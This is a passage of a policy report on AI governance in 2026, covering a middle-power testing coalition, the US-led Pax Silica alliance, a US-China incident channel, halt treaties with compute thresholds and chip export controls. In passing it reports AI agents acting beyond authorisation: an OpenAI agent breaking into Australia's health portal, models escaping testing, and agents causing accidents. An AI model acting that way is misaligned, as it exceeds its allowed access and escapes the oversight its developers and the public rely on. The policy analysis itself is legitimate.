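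| Rare earth processing | China | No | No |

The coalition has one real chokepoint. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are the only tools that can print the smallest circuit patterns, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). If the Dutch government banned ASML from selling or servicing them, manufacturers such as TSMC would eventually struggle to make more AI chips. But the chips already in data centres would keep working for years, so an embargo would do little to stop the next few generations of models.

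The Netherlands is also badly placed to use this power against the United States. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so the US government could halt production too. The two governments already disagree about who decides where ASML sells. The proposed Match Act would let the US government restrict the company's sales and servicing of older machines in China. IO+ reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill, and announced on the same trip that the Netherlands was joining Pax Silica.

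Coalition members such as Australia, Canada and South Africa have important mines, but they depend on others to process much of what they mine. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* puts China's share at about 60 per cent of mining, 90 per cent of processing and 94 per cent of permanent magnets. China restricted mineral exports to the United States in retaliation for American chip controls, then suspended some of its export controls until 10 January 2027. China has shown how much a country can do with a supply chokepoint when it is willing to accept retaliation, but no coalition member has shown that willingness over AI.

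### An American alliance with many of the same members

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other things that AI depends on. According to the list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), at least eight of the 20 countries that later signed the September call had joined by June 2026: Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The list also includes the EU. Canada, one of the coalition's most active members, was not in the alliance.

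Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the alliance, presented it at the Hudson Institute as part of winning the AI race, which he said includes making American-led systems the global default.

On 15 November ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration, which extends Pax Silica into a broader partnership on economic security. The United States signed alongside Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security and that they share the task of protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. They also resolved to set up working groups. Five were proposed, covering pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key industries, supply chains, "safe harbors" and supply-chain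 security hubs, and the security of AI itself.

Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates therefore signed both a call for mandatory testing and an American declaration on "pro-innovation" policy within eight weeks. They can honour both for now, because neither is binding and testing before release need not hold up a supply chain. The two commitments would conflict if the coalition used chips as leverage, because Pax Silica exists to prevent disruptions such as a Dutch refusal to service the machines that make Nvidia's chips.

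No EU country signed in San Francisco. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments objected to vague definitions and to the American term "superintelligence", and worried about losing their freedom to regulate. This is a modest sign that European governments will give up some American goodwill to keep their own rules, though so far they have lost only a place at one ceremony.

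Pax Silica's appeal will depend on what its working groups produce. Governments discussed what the groups might deliver over the following six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), so there may be results to judge by May 2027. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* acknowledges that critics call the alliance non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States. Still, its members could gain access to chips and investment, whereas the coalition has so far offered its own members mostly the prospect of more rules.

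### What could Washington do to members?

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Karadeglija reports. He named no specific penalty, but his administration has threatened other governments with sanctions over shipping fees and with a "very big price" over the EU's fine on Google. Coalition members have to assume it could do the same over AI. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, warn that the quarrel over European technology rules could endanger a trading relationship worth $1.5 trillion.

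The United States can also withhold the technology. In June 2026 the American government issued a directive to block foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026) by European AI Forum, an industry group. The forum called it a reminder of how much Europe depends on American suppliers. Whatever the directive's purpose, a government planning to bar an American model from its market now knows that the United States can cut off access to that model first, and to others as well.

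A coalition risks losing its members one at a time. Suppose ten members each gain 1 from a common safety rule, and the United States imposes a penalty of 3 on one of them. That country is better off leaving. If all ten share the loss equally, each loses 0.3 and still gains 0.7 overall, so the coalition can hold. Sharing doesn't help if the United States imposes the same penalty on all ten, because each would then lose 2 overall. But penalising all ten would also cost American exporters and consumers far more than penalising one.

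The EU has something like this insurance for its members. Under a law adopted in 2023, it can respond with joint trade restrictions when an outside power uses economic pressure on any of them. Kenya, Singapore and Canada have no such promise from the rest of the coalition. If the coalition's members want to bind anyone, agreeing on such a promise would be more useful than issuing another declaration.

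### A pact to prevent superintelligence

Some campaigners want middle powers (influential countries that are not superpowers) to go much further and stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that far exceeds human abilities. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* urges Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit its development.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), whose authors include ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues for starting with a coalition of middle powers. These countries can't win the race to superintelligence, so they could end up either at the mercy of a superpower that controls it or in a world where nobody does. They therefore have more to gain from prevention than the United States or China. Under the proposal, they would restrict dangerous AI research among themselves,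 verify that everyone was complying, and use their combined economic weight to bring in other countries, eventually including the superpowers.

The argument about interests is stronger than the plan. Most middle powers have few frontier developers, so a ban among themselves would restrain very little at first. The plan would therefore depend on how much pressure they could put on the United States and China, and the threat of losing a market worth perhaps a quarter of its profit is not enough to make a developer give up its most ambitious work.

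Other critics object to the whole approach. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, said of the September call that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants existing EU law and computer-crime laws enforced now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. The European AI Forum instead wants Europe to address its weakness by building more frontier AI of its own. That would give Europe more leverage, but also more to lose from limits.

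A less demanding version of the pact might still be worth having. Middle powers could negotiate a full treaty now, with a ban that takes effect only when the United States and China have both ratified it. They would give up little by signing, and the two powers would have a finished text ready if an accident changed their minds.

### How long could members hold back?

While outsiders advance, a rule that delays each new model has very different effects from one that caps what models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task leading models can complete was doubling about every four months. If that continued, the gap between the coalition's models and outsiders' models would grow as follows.

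| What members do | Length of task outsiders' models can handle, relative to members' |
|---|---|
| Test each model for two months before release | 1.4 times, and it stays there |
| Cap capability for one year | 8 times |
| Cap capability for two years | 64 times |

Task length is not the same as economic or military value, and the trend may slow. Still, a government could defend a constant two-month delay to its voters for a long time, while a cap would get harder to defend with every new model released abroad. The first member to drop the cap would also gain the most.

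Open-weight models, which anyone can download, set a second limit. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in late 2024 that the best of them were about a year behind the best closed models. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. If members barred a model because it was too good at hacking, they could expect a downloadable model with similar skills within about three to twelve months, unless developers elsewhere held back too.

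The coalition's market gives it little influence over developers who release their models for download. Many of the leading ones are Chinese, and people in Germany can download their models even if the developers sell nothing there. Members could forbid their own banks and cloud companies to run an untested model, but criminals would ignore the rule. The delay before a model is released this way is still useful if governments use it well. A few months' warning that a model can break into a common type of software gives the software's makers time to fix it before everyone has the model.

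### How much should a coalition ask for?

Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, thinks an international deal to slow AI down is unrealistic but that countries can agree on common safety rules. ControlAI asks for far more than such rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, seems to want less than Virkkunen does. Libnanews reports that after the Paris meeting she favoured closer exchanges on assessing risks but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

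Virkkunen's position best fits the evidence on a coalition without the United States and China. Common rules on testing, security and incident reports would cost developers less than access to the coalition's market is worth to them. The rules would keep members a fixed distance behind outsiders rather than a growing one, and most members have few developers of their own to hold back. A slowdown fails on all three counts unless both countries take part.

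Her position has a gap, though, because common rules that applied only from release would not have covered the summer's escapes from testing. The coalition could close part of the gap by admitting a developer's models only if the developer also secures its internal tests and reports what goes wrong in them. This condition would cover work done in San Francisco, but only by developers that want to sell to members.

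Coalition members would also need to act together when a model breaks their common rules. If the EU kept a popular American model off its market after it failed a test, Canada, Norway and Singapore would have to decide within days whether to do the same. Their businesses would want the model, and the US government would be watching their decision. Nothing these governments signed in 2026 obliges them to follow the EU.

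## Could the United States and China bind each other?

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has agreed to limit its own developers.

### What the two governments have agreed

The present talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). They had met once before on the subject, in Geneva in 2024 under President Biden, but did not reach an agreement.

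Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September produced the terms, and each government published its own version. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026". The two passages otherwise match. They say the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but they don't require anyone to test, limit or stop anything.

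The White House text doesn't specify which agencies will run the channel, how it will work or what counts as an incident, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Specialists who spoke to VOA expected different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely one is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's health portal. A similar break-in at a Chinese health portal would have met Triolo's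 test but probably not Chan's.

Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law that requires this for AI, and California's SB 53 sends reports to a state office. Since November 2025, China's cybersecurity rules have given operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious incidents and most other network operators four hours, though an accident inside an AI laboratory might not qualify. Even under a good reporting law, developers can't report an incident they haven't noticed, and OpenAI took weeks to discover the Australian break-in.

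The channel is closer to a 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow than to their Cold War hotline, with which some people have compared it. Under the agreement, each side had to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. That gave officials a fairly clear trigger for making contact, which the AI channel lacks. A channel also requires both sides to be willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

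#### Did the November exchange take place?

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be the most useful part of the arrangement so far, because governments that test models in similar ways could later agree on what a failed test means.

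The presidents discussed AI on 19 November, in a meeting that lasted about an hour. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue that month. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". "Major" is vague enough that a single drone choosing a single target might not count. Rediff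 also quotes the Chinese state news agency's version of what Xi said, which doesn't mention weapons. Bessent's version would be broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but it remains one official's description of a conversation.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the leaders agreed to establish common minimum safeguards. The claim appears in neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one, so it deserves little weight.

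### What each government says about limits

Trump opposed global AI regulation during the same visit to Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". These statements don't quite rule out a bargain with China. Kratsios objects to an outside authority over American developers, and the United States would keep a veto in an agreement between two governments.

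China speaks much more favorably about international rules, and it has binding rules at home. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must keep it free of content the state forbids. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the measures exempt research and development not offered to the public in mainland China, so they have the same gap as most Western laws. They also focus more on political content than on whether a model could escape its developer's control.

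Beijing can also act without a specific rule. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. A government with that much power could stop a training run quickly, but other countries would still have trouble telling whether it had.

China's main international proposal is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang put forward in July 2025 and which would probably be based in Shanghai. The plan emphasises coordinating rules and spreading AI to poorer countries, and doesn't propose a cap on training. At the same annual conference a year later, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships may give China influence over standards, but they would do little to restrain DeepSeek or any other Chinese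 developer.

### A halt led by two countries

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed design for something stronger. It proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

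The agreement would sort training runs by the number of computing operations they use:

- above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, training is forbidden;
- between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, it needs approval and monitoring;
- below 10<sup>22</sup>, anyone may go ahead.

These limits are very strict. The FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would only begin to apply at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hundred times the level at which this agreement would ban training altogether. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, so the agreement would ban training another model with that much compute, though people could keep using existing models.

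Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. One reason to set the limit there is that 16 H100s would need roughly five years to reach the forbidden level, assuming each does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. But they would need only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval, so small developers could pass that level without approval and without inspectors noticing.

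Even if training methods improve at the slowest rate Barnett cites, a training run at the limit could, three years from now, achieve what takes 27 times as many operations today. The agreement would therefore also restrict research that makes AI more capable or makes the rules harder to verify. This restriction is the most intrusive part of the agreement because it would forbid some scientists to work on certain ideas.

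#### Who would run it, and who would have to join

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only founding members. They could later admit other states that have great power or particular leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, but the United States and China could each gather their own evidence too. This is sensible because neither would risk its security by relying on an international agency's findings.

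A pause by the United States and China alone would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition they propose would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that refused to join could face sanctions and visa bans, and lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, members would disrupt forbidden AI projects.

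This resembles the nuclear bargain, in which two rivals cooperated to restrict everyone else, except that here the rivals would also give up what they denied to others. Smaller countries might find that fairer, but they would still have no vote on the founding council, and the September call by Finland, Norway and others suggests many would want one.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up America's lead, forgo useful AI, impose losses on industry and investors, expose some secrets to inspectors and create some risk of abuse by authoritarian governments. They also accept that the political will doesn't exist, and offer a version that governments could build up in stages. They think the drawbacks are justified because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. A government that considered this figure far too high could use the same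 council and chip tracking with a much higher threshold.

### How would the agreement end?

Before joining an agreement, governments would want to know how they could leave it. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI changes so quickly that a government's view of the risks and benefits may change too. Without a plausible way out, a government may never sign, or may sign and then cheat. But if leaving is too easy, the agreement gives states little assurance that others will keep to it, which is what they need most in a stag hunt.

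Finke found that none of nine earlier treaties and protocols on weapons and the environment set out the conditions under which it would have served its purpose. Their exit terms mainly cover members that want to leave early. An AI agreement would need to include such conditions, because most people who propose limits expect governments to relax them once AI is safer.

| Limits relax when... | In its favour | Main weakness |
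|---|---|---|
| a fixed date arrives | Nobody can dispute the date | Developers can spend the last months preparing to race |
| experts agree that AI is safe enough | It tracks the actual danger most closely | Governments may disagree with the experts |
| AI causes no serious incidents for a time | Incidents are fairly easy to count | An opponent could stage one, and calm under the limits may not last without them |
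| a joint international AI project exists | Developers no longer race each other | A state whose participation is essential could block the end |

Lifting the cap on a fixed date could also let developers make several years' worth of progress very suddenly. If the stock of AI chips doubled every year while the cap held, they would have 32 times as many chips ready to use when it lifted after five years.

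Finke recommends a mixture, in the form of a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. Like a sunset clause in domestic law, this favours the government that most wants to race, because it can end the limits by refusing to agree. A rule that kept the limits until members agreed to end them would favour the more cautious side, but fewer governments would sign it.

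In extraordinary circumstances, a member could also leave early with four months' notice. Finke intends this for cases where an outsider suddenly gets enough chips to compete. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond before the outsider could use a new one. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out. Nuclear treaties with similar clauses have a mixed record. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still dispute North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

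Five years is also longer than an American presidential term. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An agreement signed in 2027 would last until 2032, three years after Trump leaves office. If the Senate had not consented to the agreement, his successor could probably abandon it.

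### Which options could disappear?

If governments wait, a halt may no longer be possible. Barnett identifies 15 ways this could happen and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. The ratings don't measure how likely each is, and Barnett warns that nobody can reliably recognise a point of no return before passing it.

| How reversible? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; a new kind of AI that needs much less computing; building a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive and spread by itself |
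| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones; training across many small sites; failure of limits on research; society coming to depend on AI; a war or a wider spread of power among states |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspections; no credible punishment for cheats |

Diplomats can do most about two of the reversible problems, the refusal of inspections and the lack of punishment. Most items in the top row could happen during ordinary commercial competition, without any government deciding on them, which strengthens the case for registering chips early. The two governments could also exchange the locations of their large data centres before either is ready to negotiate a cap.

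Barnett's analysis also gives a reason to start with two countries. At present, the United States and China could each bring in their allies. If frontier development spread to more countries, or if more countries stopped following either power, the talks would need far more participants. A war between the two, most obviously over Taiwan, would probably end any negotiation over inspections and give both sides a stronger reason to race.

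### The leader won't stop and the follower won't stay behind

Sceptics say no such bargain is possible because the United States won't stop while it has the best models, and China won't sign an agreement that keeps it behind. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said on a panel covered by VOA that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. A gap of this size may be the worst for an agreement, because the United States still has a lead to protect and China still hopes to close it.

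The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Japan to three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan came to resent this, demanded equality, and in 1934 gave the two years' notice that ended the treaty. The American and Soviet limits on nuclear missiles lasted longer, partly because the two arsenals were roughly equal. Still, the naval treaty held for 14 years, and even a seven-year pause in frontier AI development would be valuable to anyone who thinks safety research needs time.

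#### When fear changes the answer

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a race is worth much less if the winner may lose control of what it builds. A version of Aarne and Petrie's model shows how strong that fear would have to be for both countries to prefer a freeze. It values a race by multiplying the prize by the chance of winning and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth 1.5 to each country, and a freeze is worth 1.2 to the United States, which stays ahead, and 0.6 to China, which stays behind. The Americans think they have an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the Chinese put their own chance at 50 per cent. These estimates can't both be right, but rivals often overrate themselves. Tighter chip controls raise the American estimate to 95 per cent and lower the Chinese one to 30 per cent.

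| Risk of catastrophe | Chip controls | Value of racing to the US | Value of racing to China | Who accepts the freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | As now | 1.08 | 0.68 | Only the US |
| 10 per cent | Tighter | 1.28 | 0.41 | Only China |
| One in three | As now | 0.80 | 0.50 | Both |
| One in three | Tighter | 0.95 | 0.30 | Both |

If both governments think the risk of catastrophe is one in three, they accept the freeze whatever the state of chip controls. If they think it is 10 per cent, one country would rather race in each case. The sceptics are therefore right about governments that consider a catastrophe unlikely, though a concession could still make the freeze acceptable to both. In the top row, if the United States gave China something that each side values at 0.1, the United States would still get 1.1 from the freeze and China would get 0.7, so both would do better than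 by racing.

These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the two governments knows what their leaders believe, but the events of 2026 provide some clues. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed AI agents that behave in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, Arab48 reports. Both countries now say publicly that humans must stay in control. Shortly after American AI agents caused several accidents, the US administration agreed to discuss such accidents with China, its main rival, even though it rejects global governance of AI.

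But statements are easy to make, and neither government has yet given anything up. A government would show serious fear more convincingly by limiting its own developers, or by offering to do so if the other did the same. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. China may also have other reasons to talk. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged in May that Beijing wanted to prevent new American tariffs and export controls.

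The two sides could also misunderstand each other. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators explained America's interest in AI talks as fear that China was getting ahead. If an offer of restraint looks like weakness, it gives the other side a reason to speed up. The year's evidence suggests that both sides fear accidents enough to support a warning channel, but not that either leader considers the danger great enough to give up the race. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), however, call the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

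### What chip controls do to the bargain

The United States tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met and requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

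Controls like these preserve the American lead, as they are meant to, and that may be a good aim if the alternative is an unrestricted race that China wins. They also give the United States something to offer, because China badly wants the chips. But in the second row of the table, tighter controls make the United States so confident of winning that it no longer wants the freeze. A deal would still be possible in theory if China made concessions, such as accepting stricter inspections. But China has spent the year trying to escape the controls, so it is unlikely to make concessions for an agreement that would also keep it behind.

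The United States could use its chip export controls as bargaining power only if it were willing to lift them in return for Chinese limits on AI. So far it has treated them mostly as a trade matter. When the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, it asked for a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 Trump suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If China can get them by waiting, it has less reason to offer anything for them.

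China also has leverage. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The wider trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. With so much at stake in trade, negotiators on both sides may prefer to use their leverage on trade rather than on AI limits.

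Congress could make the problem worse by passing the chip restrictions proposed for the annual defence bill. These would stop a president from relaxing the controls without getting anything in return, but they would also prevent him or her from relaxing them in exchange for valuable concessions. A better law would let the president relax the controls only if China accepted specified limits on training and allowed inspectors to verify compliance.

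The controls also affect whether anyone could verify an agreement. Barnett recommends limiting exports of chipmaking machines, which keeps production in a few factories where inspectors could count the chips. Limits on the chips themselves encourage smuggling, and smuggled chips are the hardest to find later. In a case Barnett cites, American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder in March 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators expect further curbs to push their companies towards self-sufficiency, which would eventually mean more factories to monitor.

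The United States could instead sell China some chips that report their own location. China would get computing power it wants, and both countries could more easily check compliance with a later agreement. But Beijing would be hard to persuade. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over whether the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market, contained hidden tracking features. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese engineers would probably have to help design the device, or at least take it apart, before their government allowed it into a data centre.
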